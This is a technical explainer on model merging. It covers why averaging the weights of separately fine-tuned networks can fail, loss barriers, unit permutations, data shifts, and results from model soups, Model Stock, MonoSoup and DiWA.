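# Why averaging the weights of separately fine-tuned networks fails when their training data differ

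## What it means to average network weights

A neural network is a fixed sequence of calculations whose results depend on a long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Developers usually train a network in two stages. Pretraining, which is very expensive, fits the network to a very large, general dataset. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular job. Fine-tuning is cheap, so developers can make many fine-tuned networks from one pretrained network.

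Model merging combines several of these fine-tuned networks into one by arithmetic on their weights. The simplest merge takes the mean of every weight. The merged network takes no more compute to run than any one of its sources. Merging requires the weights but not the training data, which helps when, for example, hospitals cannot share their scans. Merging is now common. According to *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), merged models make up roughly 30% of those on a public leaderboard for open language models.

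A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging two good sets of weights can produce a useless network. In practice, plain averaging often works when all the copies were fine-tuned on the same data, but it can fail when their data differ.

### Averaging weights and averaging predictions

Call the pretrained weights θ₀ the shared start, and the weights of M models fine-tuned from it θ₁ to θ_M. A model fine-tuned on one domain or task is an expert. There are two natural ways to pool the models, and Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write both as means. With f(x, θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x, they are:

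Uniform average: f(x, (θ₁ + … + θ_M)/M)

Prediction ensemble: (f(x, θ₁) + … + f(x, θ_M))/M

The uniform average, which practitioners call a model soup, takes the mean of the models' weights and runs the single resulting network. The prediction ensemble runs every model and takes the mean of their outputs. Ensembles are an old and fairly dependable way to improve accuracy, but running an ensemble of ten models takes ten times as much computation as running one. Practitioners average weights in the hope of getting close to the ensemble's accuracy while running only one model.

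A fine-tuned model's task vector is its weights minus the shared starting weights, τ = θ − θ₀. The term comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022). The uniform average is the shared start plus the mean of the task vectors, which is their sum multiplied by 1/M. Ilharco and colleagues instead choose the multiplier using held-out data. On eight image tasks, ranging from satellite pictures to traffic signs, merging two fine-tuned models this way kept 98.9% of their separate accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%.

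An image classifier has two parts that behave differently under averaging. The encoder is the stack of layers that turns a picture into features, a list of numbers describing it. The classification head is the last linear layer, which turns those features into one score per class. Fine-tuning on new classes usually means attaching a new head, and if one expert has ten classes and another has forty, their heads have no corresponding weights to average. Ilharco and colleagues avoided this problem by using models that need no new head, and noted that one could otherwise merge only the shared weights.

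### A network with two weights

The gap between the uniform average and the ensemble appears even in the smallest two-layer network, which takes a single number x as input. The first layer multiplies x by a₁ and the second multiplies the result by a₂, so the output is a₁a₂x. We write this model as the pair (a₁, a₂).

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by two weights in turn. Networks with weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) both compute 3x, so an ensemble that averages their outputs also computes 3x. Averaging their weights instead gives (2, 2), and that network computes 4x.

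One network does its tripling in the first layer and the other does it in the second. Multiplying one linear layer by a constant and dividing the next by the same constant never changes the function. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst et al., 2026) counts such rescalings among a network's parameter symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function exactly the same. Averaging the weights of two networks that differ only by such a symmetry can produce a network that computes a different function.

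For any two models (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), the error of the average relative to the ensemble is the product of the means minus the mean of the products:

(a₁ + b₁)/2 · (a₂ + b₂)/2 − (a₁a₂ + b₁b₂)/2

Multiplying out and collecting terms over 4 leaves (a₁b₂ + b₁a₂ − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂)/4, which factors into

−(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂)/4

In the example, the gaps between the models are 2 in the first layer and −2 in the second, so the error is +1, the difference between the coefficients in 4x and 3x. When both gaps have the same sign, the average has a smaller coefficient than the ensemble. For example, (1, 1) and (3, 3) compute x and 9x, so their ensemble computes 5x, but their average computes 4x. The same identity holds when the layers are matrices rather than single numbers, as long as the matrices are kept in order.

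The error is a product of two gaps, so it shrinks quickly as the models get closer. Halving both gaps, to (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), reduces the error from 1 to 0.25. If the models have the same weight in either layer, the error is zero, however much they differ in the other.

If several classifiers share the same encoder and differ only in their linear heads, averaging the heads gives exactly the same raw scores as running all the heads and averaging their scores. This holds however deep or nonlinear the encoder is, because every head receives the same features. Averaging probabilities instead gives a slightly different result, because converting scores to probabilities is a nonlinear step. Once fine-tuning makes the encoders differ too, the equality is no longer guaranteed.

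A general network has no such simple formula, but the quadratic behaviour remains. Ramé and colleagues prove that the uniform average differs from the prediction ensemble by a term of order Δ², where Δ is the largest distance from any source model to the average. The first-order effects cancel because the models' deviations from their mean add up to zero, leaving only second-order and higher effects. The result does not specify the constant in front of Δ², which could be very large in a network with dozens of layers, so people mostly settle the matter by experiment.

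The ensemble must also perform well, because an averaged network that matches a bad ensemble perfectly is just as bad.

### Loss barriers

Researchers usually take two trained models, θ_A and θ_B, and evaluate networks along the straight line between their weights, at (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B for α from 0 to 1. The uniform average is the midpoint, α = ½. Loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and a loss barrier is a rise in loss along the line relative to the losses at its ends. If there is almost no barrier, the two models have linear connectivity.

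Papers use different baselines to measure how much the loss rises along the line between two networks. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) subtracts the mean of the two endpoint losses from the highest loss on the line. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) compares the loss at each point with a linear interpolation between the endpoint losses. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) subtracts the worse of the two endpoint losses.

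Suppose the two ends of the path have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, and the loss climbs evenly between them. Frankle and colleagues' measure gives a barrier of 0.2, even though the path has no bump, while the other two measures give zero. If the loss instead reaches 0.6 by the midpoint and stays there until the far end, Kwok and colleagues' measure now gives 0.2, but Song and Zheng's still gives zero. The choice of measure matters little when both models do equally well on the test data, but it matters a good deal for experts, because an expert usually does worse on another expert's data than on its own.

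Frankle and colleagues tested whether the randomness in training changes where a network ends up. Training presents examples in random order and often alters them at random, for instance by flipping or cropping images. They trained two copies of a network with identical starting weights on the same dataset, using different random orders and alterations. They then measured error, the share of images the network gets wrong, at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the two sets of trained weights, and counted a rise of less than 2% as no barrier.

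When the copies split at the start of training, while their weights were still random, averaging worked only for LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, whose error rose by less than one percentage point. For every other network, the error partway along the line between the copies reached the level of random guessing.

They then trained a single network for a while before copying it. The barrier shrank the longer they waited, and it disappeared surprisingly early:

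| Network | Dataset | Share of training before copies stay connected |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small images) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (large photo collection) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

The state of the network at the moment of copying matters, not how much training time the copies have left in which to drift apart. Frankle and colleagues checked this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by giving the copies a full-length training run regardless of when they split, and the results were indistinguishable from the earlier ones. The figures in the table are for test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point they tried.

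Fine-tuning from a pretrained network is an extreme case of copying late. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned pairs of ResNet-50 networks from one ImageNet checkpoint. Each pair was fine-tuned on one type of image: chest X-rays, or photographs, clipart or quick doodles from the DomainNet collection. There was generally no barrier between the two networks in a pair, and some points between them performed slightly better than either network. Pairs trained on the same data from random weights had clear barriers, which were only slightly smaller when both networks started from identical random weights.

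So the common starting point must also be a trained one. Kwok and colleagues trained two copies of a network on the same data in the same order, with no random differences between them, and slightly changed one copy's weights at a chosen moment. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough for the copies to end up separated by a barrier. Pretrained networks withstood disturbances orders of magnitude larger. But a pretrained start does not guarantee stability, which varied a lot from task to task, and in some cases more pretraining made a language model less stable.

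A simple explanation for all this would be that fine-tuned models stay close to their starting point and hence to each other. Song and Zheng give the bound behind this idea. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds some constant K, the loss at the midpoint exceeds the mean of the two models' losses by at most K/8 times the squared distance between them. The same square appears in the two-layer example.

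Neyshabur and colleagues' measurements only partly fit the explanation. For clipart, two fine-tuned models were 178 apart in weight space, while two models trained from random weights were 822 apart. For the chest X-rays, the distances differed only modestly, at 200 and 255, yet only the randomly started pair had a barrier. Distance seems to be a poor guide to whether a barrier exists unless we also know something about the curvature or which weights have moved.

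### Hidden units in a different order

Some of the difficulty in averaging independently trained networks comes from the arbitrary order of the hidden units in each layer. A hidden unit is one of the intermediate numbers that a layer computes. Shuffling the units, along with the weights leading into and out of them, does not change the function the network computes. Bürgin and colleagues state this for a network W₂η(W₁x), where η is a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately. Reordering the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way does not change the output. A network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L such reorderings.

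Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their weights, doesn't change the function it computes, but averaging the original and reordered weights can destroy that function. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units that each pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The first unit receives x and the second receives −x, and the output is the first unit's value minus the second's, which equals x. The weights into the units are (1, −1), and so are the weights out of them. Swapping the two units changes both lists to (−1, 1), but the output is still x. Averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the output is zero for every input.

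Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network mostly avoid this problem. By the end of pretraining, each unit has a role, such as responding to a certain texture, and fine-tuning adjusts that role more than it replaces it. Unit 57 in one fine-tuned model therefore still corresponds to unit 57 in another. Crisostomi gives this as part of the reason why fine-tuned models connect so much better than independently trained ones. It probably also explains why starting from identical random weights helps so little, because the units have no established roles for training to preserve.

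The alternative is to reorder the units after training. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists this and branching from a common checkpoint as the two known ways to get linearly connected networks, and *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) gives much the same account. A reordering algorithm called Git Re-Basin connected two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10.

Reordering does not always work. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) tested it by resetting parts of a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) to random weights, retraining it, and searching for a matching order of its attention heads, the parallel units inside each attention layer. The models were reliably connectable when only the first attention layer was reset. When the whole model was reset, they were connectable only on small datasets, and an extensive search found no connection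 on ImageNet or three large text collections. Either the search missed the right order or large independently trained models differ in more than order. In both cases, reordering cannot yet fully replace a shared starting point.

### Two ways for the data to differ

In the experiments of Frankle and colleagues, all the copies trained on one dataset, and the test images came from the same source. In real uses of averaging, the models may have trained on different data from one another, or the test data may differ from everything that any of them saw. Either can happen without the other. For example, ten models might be fine-tuned on the same photographs and then tested on sketches. The training data alone differ when each hospital trains its own model and the tests use new patients from those same hospitals.

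*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) provides a standard vocabulary for how two datasets can differ. It starts from features of the input that do not determine the label, such as the drawing style of a picture or the colour of a digit. A diversity shift is a change in which inputs occur, with the correct label for each input unchanged. For example, the training set may contain photographs and the test set sketches, with dogs labelled "dog" in both. A correlation shift is a change in how inputs relate to labels. The paper's example is Colored MNIST, in which handwritten digits are coloured red or green so that colour strongly predicts the label in training but predicts the opposite label at test time. A network that has learned to rely on colour then does badly.

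Ye and colleagues also put numbers on the two shifts. Let p and q be the distributions of the two datasets, z a feature of this kind and y the label:

Diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features that occur in only one dataset

Correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over features that occur in both

Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. If red and green are equally common in both datasets, and colour points to the right one of two labels 90% of the time in training and 10% in testing, the correlation shift is 0.8 and the diversity shift is zero. Ye and colleagues measured a non-trivial correlation shift even between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a later test set that looks just like the original. Ramé and colleagues later used "diversity shift" a little more loosely, for any change in the distribution of inputs, including changes in how often familiar inputs appear.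 *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) keeps the stricter sense, in which the test inputs come from a region that the training data never covered.

These terms were made for comparing training data with test data, but they apply just as well to the training sets of two experts. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, study that case with networks that start from identical random weights. In their mildest test, they split a dataset into random halves with the same mix of labels, trained one copy on each half, and held the random ordering fixed so that only the images differed. Loss barriers still appeared for every architecture except perceptrons (plain fully connected networks) with a single hidden layer. Uneven label mixes and satellite images taken at different light frequencies could also break connectivity. Larger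 batches and smaller learning rates helped in part. Accuracy fell by as much as 15% even with some loss barriers of only 0.1 to 1, so a low barrier does not rule out a large drop in accuracy.

Networks fine-tuned from pretrained weights can average well even when their training data differ. Neyshabur and colleagues also interpolated between models fine-tuned on different DomainNet styles, for instance one on photographs and one on doodles, and tested them on clipart, which was new to both. They found no barrier, and accuracy was higher in the middle of the line than at either end. The same happened for other pairings of styles.

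The styles in that experiment differ by a diversity shift, and all of them share the same 345 classes. Experts separated by a correlation shift are harder to combine. If one has learned that red means yes and the other that red means no, their scores for a red input cancel, and the prediction ensemble gets no useful information from that cue. Starting from the same weights can keep the hidden units in the same order and the models close together, but it cannot resolve this conflict.

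## Averaging models fine-tuned on the same images

Developers usually fine-tune many models with different hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step). They then keep the model that scores best on held-out images and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, the best-known success of weight averaging, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the models' weights instead.

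"Model soups" started from CLIP, a network pretrained on pairs of images and captions, and fine-tuned it 72 times on ImageNet. Every run started from the same weights and used the same images, but the learning rate, length of training, image alterations and a few other settings were chosen at random. The paper tested the resulting models on ImageNet and on five other test sets that none of them had trained on: newly collected photographs, artistic renditions, sketches, objects in unusual positions, and photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong.

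### Uniform and greedy soups

The uniform soup averages all 72 models, good and bad. The greedy soup is more selective:

1. Hold back about 2% of the training images for validation, and sort the models by their accuracy on them.
2. Start the soup with the most accurate model.
3. Try adding the next model to the average. Keep it if validation accuracy does not fall, and otherwise discard it.
4. Continue down the list.

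The greedy soup cannot do worse than the best single model on the validation images, because it starts from that model. It kept only 5 of the 72 models. Wortsman and colleagues also tried a learned soup, which uses gradient descent on the validation images to choose how much of each model to include. One version chooses these proportions separately for each layer.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy on five shifted sets (%) |
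|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Learned soup | 80.89 | 51.07 |
| Learned soup, by layer | 81.37 | 50.87 |
| Prediction ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy prediction ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

Compared with the best single model, the uniform soup lost 0.4 points on ImageNet but gained 3.6 points on the shifted sets, while the greedy soup improved on both. For single models, accuracy on ImageNet was a poor predictor of accuracy under shift. The second-best model scored 79.89% on ImageNet, half a point behind the best, but 43.87% on the shifted sets, four points behind.

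Choosing proportions separately for each layer gave the best ImageNet accuracy of any soup, but it beat the greedy soup by only about a third of a percentage point. It also requires holding every model in memory at once, which is hard with large networks.

The method also worked on a much larger network, ViT-G. The greedy soup kept 14 of 58 fine-tuned models and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, against 90.72% for the single model that did best in validation. With ALIGN, another network pretrained on images and text, all 12 fine-tuned models were accurate, and even the uniform soup beat the best of them.

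The gains are not guaranteed, even when the models differ only in their random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and other random choices. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, averaged the weights of four such copies of a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. The averaged model scored 0.3 points above the four models' average score, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +1.3, so averaging had no clear effect in either direction.

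### When averaging fails on the same data

Averaging can fail when a model is fine-tuned with a high learning rate. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned one of a pair of CLIP models with a learning rate ten times their usual one, error rose along the line between the two models' weights. The greedy soup mostly avoids this problem because models trained at very high learning rates also tend to be less accurate, so it leaves them out.

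Their text experiments show how badly a uniform soup can fail. They fine-tuned BERT and T5, two families of language models, on four classification tasks, with 32 runs for each combination of model and task. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the best BERT-base model scored 59.1 and the uniform soup scored 0.0, which is no better than chance. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, BERT-large fell from 88.8 to 15.8. The greedy soup beat the best single model in 10 of the 20 combinations and matched it in the other 10, while the uniform soup never beat it.

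Wortsman and colleagues suggest that the wide range of settings may be the cause. The learning rates varied by a factor of a thousand, and some of the models were probably poor before averaging. But all 32 models in each soup had trained on the same data. So if an average of experts from different hospitals fails, the difference in their data is only one possible cause. A useful check is whether averaging works for models trained with the same settings on the same data.

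Soups also don't improve calibration the way ensembles do. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. With 20 CLIP models that differed only in their random seed, both the soup and the ensemble were more accurate than a single model, but only the ensemble was better calibrated.

The gain from averaging also depends on which pretrained model the networks start from. Soups of models pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which is smaller and less varied than CLIP's training set, gained less than soups of CLIP models. Language models, like image classifiers, need a shared pretrained start. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that averages of separately pretrained language models scored close to random guessing. When the models continued training from pretrained weights, soups slightly outperformed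 ensembles.

### A soup of models from different datasets

In an appendix, Wortsman and colleagues also averaged models that had trained on different data. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on six datasets: ImageNet, CIFAR-10, and collections of food, cars, scenes and textures. These datasets have different classes, so their classification heads cannot be averaged. The researchers instead used the part of CLIP that reads text to build a head for each dataset from its class names. They froze these heads during fine-tuning and averaged only the image encoders.

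They then tested the soup on CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10, using a head built from the CIFAR-100 class names. A soup of the six models and the original CLIP scored 6.4 points higher than CLIP alone, with no training on labelled CIFAR-100 images. The choice of models substantially affected the result.

Averaging models with different training data helped on a dataset that was new to all of them, as in Neyshabur and colleagues' test on clipart. But the averaged model could improve on a new dataset while losing much of what each expert had learned about its own, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether one average can replace all six experts.

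### What separates a soup from an ensemble

Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for the difference in loss between a soup of two models and their prediction ensemble. As before, α is the position along the line between the two models, and α = ½ is the uniform average:

L_soup − L_ens ≈ α(1 − α)/2 · [ −d²L_soup/dα² + β² · E_x Var(Δf_Y(x)) ]

A positive result means the ensemble is better. β is a constant that rescales the scores so that the soup's confidence matches its accuracy. Δf(x) is the list of differences between the two models' class scores for input x. The variance is over classes Y drawn from the soup's predicted probabilities, and E_x averages it over inputs.

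The first term in the brackets depends on how the soup's loss curves along the line. If the loss forms a bowl, its second derivative is positive and the term favours the soup. If there is a loss barrier, the second derivative is negative near the top and the term favours the ensemble.

The second term is never negative, so it always favours the ensemble. It is small when the two models give similar scores or when the soup is confident. Suppose the two classes are cat and dog, and moving from one model to the other raises the cat score by 2 and lowers the dog score by 2. If the soup gives each class a probability of 50%, the variance is 4. If it gives cat 99%, the variance is about 0.16. With β = 1 and α = ½, the factor in front of the brackets is ⅛, so the term contributes 0.5 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

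If the scores change linearly along the line, the soup and the ensemble give identical scores, and the two terms cancel. All the curvature in the loss then comes from converting scores to loss, and this curvature equals the second term. Subtracting the second term from the total curvature leaves the part caused by the network's own nonlinearity, which is the only reason a soup and an ensemble can differ. A soup therefore beats the ensemble only if the loss curves upward along the line by more than the second term.

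The researchers tested the formula on 21 pairs of models, at several points along each line. Its predictions correlated strongly with the true differences and mostly had the right sign, but only after the researchers excluded models trained at the high learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Those models had moved far from the shared start, and the derivation assumes that scores are not too far from linear. The formula helps explain why good soups work, but it is least reliable when averaging is most likely to fail.

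### Angles between task vectors

Wortsman and colleagues also looked for a simple measurement that goes with a successful average. They treated the shared start as the origin and measured the angle φ between two task vectors:

cos φ = (τ₁ · τ₂) / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖)

An angle of zero means fine-tuning moved both models in the same direction, and 90 degrees means the two movements had no overall direction in common. Angles between the models' complete weight vectors are much smaller, because both contain the same pretrained weights. The gain for each pair is the accuracy of the averaged model minus the mean accuracy of the two fine-tuned models. Gains were larger for pairs with angles nearer 90 degrees. Changing the learning rate or the image alterations along with the random seed could produce these larger angles.

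One explanation is that each task vector contains a part shared by all the runs and a part specific to one run. Averaging keeps the shared part and shrinks the specific parts because they point in unrelated directions. Averaging two nearly identical models cancels little because they barely differ. Models that moved in different directions also tend to make different mistakes, which makes an ensemble of them useful.

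This relationship has limits. Wortsman and colleagues left out learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and above, where averages can fail. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, studied a wider range by fine-tuning CLIP on satellite images. A learning rate of 10⁻⁴ gave the largest gain from averaging, four times the gain at 10⁻⁶, but it also produced the worst individual models. The best averaged model came from a moderate rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. In separate experiments with networks trained from scratch, the gain grew as training became noisier and the models' features became less alike, but it shrank again when the noise increased further.

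### Pulling the average toward the shared start

In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet 50 times with the same hyperparameters but different random seeds. Within each layer, all 50 task vectors had nearly the same length, and the angle between them was nearly the same for every pair. Each layer's weights therefore lie on a thin shell around a common centre, which the researchers estimated by averaging all 50 models.

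| Models averaged | Distance from centre | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy on five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.13 | 79.72 | 46.37 |
| 2 | 9.19 | 80.24 | 47.76 |
| 3 | 7.44 | 80.35 | 48.18 |
| 5 | 5.63 | 80.47 | 48.53 |
| 50 | about 0 | 80.59 | 48.85 |

Most of the gain came from the first few models. The averaged weights' distance from the centre is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, as is the error when independent random errors are averaged. Jang and colleagues also generated random weights around the centre without any training, and those closer to the centre were more accurate.

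They suspect that soups work mainly by getting close to the centre, and that variety in hyperparameters matters less. To test this, they took two hyperparameter settings from a greedy soup and averaged 20 models for each. Averaging single models from the two settings improved accuracy. Interpolating between the two 20-model averages did not, because averaging had already removed most of the randomness within each setting.

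Training 50 models is expensive, so their method, Model Stock, estimates the centre from two. With the shared start as the origin, call the length of each task vector l and the angle between them θ. The dot product of two different task vectors is l² cos θ. The centre is the average of very many task vectors, so its dot product with any one of them is also l² cos θ. The average of two task vectors has a squared length of l²(1 + cos θ)/2. Dividing l² cos θ by this gives the fraction t of the average that comes closest to the centre:

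t = 2 cos θ / (1 + cos θ)

merged layer = t · (average of the two models) + (1 − t) · (shared start)

If the angle is 0, t is 1 and the result is the plain average. At 60 degrees t is ⅔, so the layer moves a third of the way back to its pretrained weights. At 90 degrees t is 0 and the layer returns to them completely. For N models the formula becomes

t = N cos θ / (1 + (N − 1) cos θ)

At 60 degrees, ten models give t = 0.91. The plain average of many models is already close to the centre, so it needs little correction.

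Each layer has its own angle and therefore its own t. Biases (constants added to each unit) and classification heads had smaller angles than the other layers, so they keep more of their fine-tuning. Using one angle for the whole network lowered accuracy from 80.12% to 79.69% on ImageNet and from 48.84% to 46.40% on the shifted sets.

Jang and colleagues merged two models by applying the formula once, after training. The merged model scored 80.3% on ImageNet and 50.4% under distribution shift, while a plain average of the same two models scored 80.2% and 47.8%. The full method, which also merges the models after every pass through the training data, scored 81.19% and 48.69%. That is slightly better on ImageNet than the greedy soup of Wortsman's CLIP models and two points worse under shift, but the method needs only two training runs instead of about 70.

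Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, repeated the comparison using two of the published Model Stock checkpoints. On three shifted sets, the original CLIP averaged 47.2% accuracy, and the two fine-tuned models averaged 41.3% and 41.9%. The plain average of their weights reached 43.6%, and Model Stock reached 48.9%. Model Stock also had higher ImageNet accuracy than the plain average, 79.7% against 79.0%.

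Moving back toward the pretrained weights seems to help in its own right, beyond the benefit of getting close to the centre. Jang and colleagues merged two models once with Model Stock, and the result scored 50.4% under distribution shift, higher than the average of all 50 models, even though it was much farther from the centre. In their maps of test error, the best point for each shifted test set lay between the centre and the pretrained weights, and for the harder sets it was much nearer the pretrained weights.

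### Recovering accuracy from a single model

If moving back toward the shared starting point helps, one model might be enough. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model soups need only one ingredient* by applying a method called MonoSoup to 70 CLIP models that Wortsman's team had released.

MonoSoup takes the change that fine-tuning made to each layer and uses singular value decomposition to write it as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size. The energy of a pattern is its size squared. One version puts the largest patterns, up to 80% of the total energy, in a high-energy part and the rest in a low-energy part. It then multiplies the parts by

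λ_low = ρ + (1 − ρ)c

λ_high = 1 − λ_low

where c is the square root of the low-energy part's share of the energy, and ρ is the squared ratio between the largest pattern in that part and the largest pattern overall. If the low-energy part has 20% of the energy and ρ is close to zero, the multipliers are about 0.45 and 0.55. They always add up to 1, so MonoSoup shrinks the change in every layer, though not evenly.

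The researchers report results for four of the models:

| Fine-tuned model | ImageNet, before → after (%) | Shifted sets, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best under shift | 78.11 → 78.29 | 50.67 → 51.60 |
| Worst under shift | 76.53 → 78.55 | 36.71 → 44.21 |
| Best on ImageNet | 80.38 → 80.03 | 47.96 → 49.95 |
| Worst on ImageNet | 74.99 → 77.76 | 38.64 → 46.54 |

The weakest models gained most. An automatic version, which does not need the 80% threshold, had slightly smaller gains under shift.

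WiSE-FT, a simpler method, does nearly as well as MonoSoup under distribution shift. It moves all the weights the same fraction of the way back to the shared starting point. With the fraction that worked best on the shifted datasets, WiSE-FT came within a point of MonoSoup on those datasets for all four models, and beat it on the model that was worst under shift. MonoSoup's main advantages were that it didn't require searching for the best fraction and usually kept more accuracy on ImageNet.

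Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also applied Model Stock to all 2,415 pairs of the 70 models. Many merged models were worse than the better of their two source models, both on ImageNet and under distribution shift. The pairs that improved on both had task vectors at small angles to each other, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Wortsman's team that larger angles gave larger gains.

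The two studies measured different things. Wortsman's team compared a plain average with the mean accuracy of its two source models, which is an easier target than the accuracy of the better one. For example, merging the model that was best on ImageNet with the one that was worst under distribution shift gave 78.43% on ImageNet, almost exactly the mean of the two but two points below the better model. Model Stock also discards more of the fine-tuning as the angle grows, so a pair near 90 degrees keeps little of it.

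Part of a soup's gain under distribution shift may come from shrinking the fine-tuning changes, because averaging task vectors that point in different directions shortens them. Shrinking one model's changes does not explain the gain on ImageNet, where MonoSoup slightly lowered the best single model's accuracy, to 80.03%, while the greedy soup raised it to 81.03%.

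## Averaging training runs for an unseen domain

The soups of CLIP models were tuned for ImageNet but also did well on sketches and artistic renditions. Ramé and colleagues made unfamiliar images the main target. Their method, Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA), fine-tunes many copies of one pretrained network on the same mixture of domains, such as photographs and clipart, and averages their weights. They then test the result on a domain that no copy was fine-tuned on, such as paintings. The averaging is the same as in a model soup, but Ramé and colleagues add a theory of when it should help.

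### The DomainBed tests

DomainBed is a standard set of tests for this problem. It fixes the training procedure and the network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so that methods can be compared fairly. *Rethinking GA2Ms* recounts that, under these conditions, careful ordinary training matched or beat many specialised methods.

Ramé and colleagues used DomainBed's five collections of real images, each with four to six domains. PACS, for instance, has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and TerraIncognita has pictures of wild animals from cameras at four sites. They used each domain in turn as the test set and pooled the images from the other domains. Every run trained on 80% of that pool and used the rest for validation.

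For each test domain, they fine-tuned 20 models with randomly chosen hyperparameters and repeated this with three random splits of the pool. The best single run in the table below is the one with the highest validation accuracy.

| Accuracy on the unseen domain (%) | Best single run | Prediction ensemble of 20 | Average of 20 | Average of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.9 | 88.1 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
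| VLCS | 78.1 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| OfficeHome | 69.4 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| TerraIncognita | 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 51.9 |
| DomainNet | 44.3 | 47.0 | 47.4 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 65.6 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 68.0 |

The average of 20 models beat the best single run by two points and slightly beat the ensemble of the same 20 models. The gain was close to three points on PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, but only 0.3 on VLCS. The last column shows the result of combining all 60 models from the three splits, which had trained on slightly different images. Accuracy still rose a little further, which Ramé and colleagues attribute mainly to the larger number of models.

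The previous record was 66.9%, set by SWAD, which averages weights from many points along a single training run. Averaging the weights of just five separate runs reached 67.1%. The main drawback is the amount of training required. The paper's main DomainBed results took 2,640 runs. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025), which uses an 18-model DiWA as a baseline, also notes the need to train several models.

### A shared head and mild settings

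DiWA works only under two conditions. One is that all runs must start from the same classification head as well as the same pretrained encoder. Pretraining doesn't supply a head for the new classes, so each run could begin with its own random one. Each encoder would then adapt to a different head, and the averaged encoder would have to work with the averaged head. In the network with two weights, the error of the average was the product of the gaps in the two layers, and different heads create a gap in the last layer before training begins.

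The simplest fix is to give every run the same random head. A better fix is linear probing, in which the head is trained alone while the encoder stays frozen, and every run then starts from that head. This raised the mean accuracy of the 20-model average from 66.8% to 67.6%, although it also improved the best single run by one percentage point. The runs in the table above used linear probing.

The other condition is that the hyperparameters must not vary too much. Ramé and colleagues used learning rates between 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a fixed batch size. DomainBed's usual ranges are much wider, with learning rates up to about 3 × 10⁻⁴. They tested both conditions with art as the unseen domain of OfficeHome:

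| Setting | Average of 20 (%) | Prediction ensemble of 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared head, mild ranges | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Different heads, mild ranges | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Shared head, wide ranges | 56.6 | 64.3 |

Different heads made the models more varied, which helped the ensemble but hurt the average. Wide ranges hurt both because some of the runs were poor, but the average lost almost 11 points while the ensemble lost less than 2. In pairs of models, the mistakes also differed more when the learning rates were further apart, but when the rates were too far apart, the average no longer matched the ensemble.

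### Four parts of the expected error

To explain why averaging helps, Ramé and colleagues split the expected error into four parts. Imagine repeating the whole training procedure many times. For a test input x with correct output y, let f̄(x) be the mean output over all these repetitions. If we measure error by squared distance from the correct output, the expected error of an average of M runs at x is

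bias² + variance/M + covariance × (M − 1)/M + O(Δ²)

- The bias is y − f̄(x), the error that remains in the mean output.
- The variance is the expected squared distance between one run's output and f̄(x).
- The covariance measures how much two runs tend to miss f̄(x) in the same direction. It is the expected product of their two deviations.
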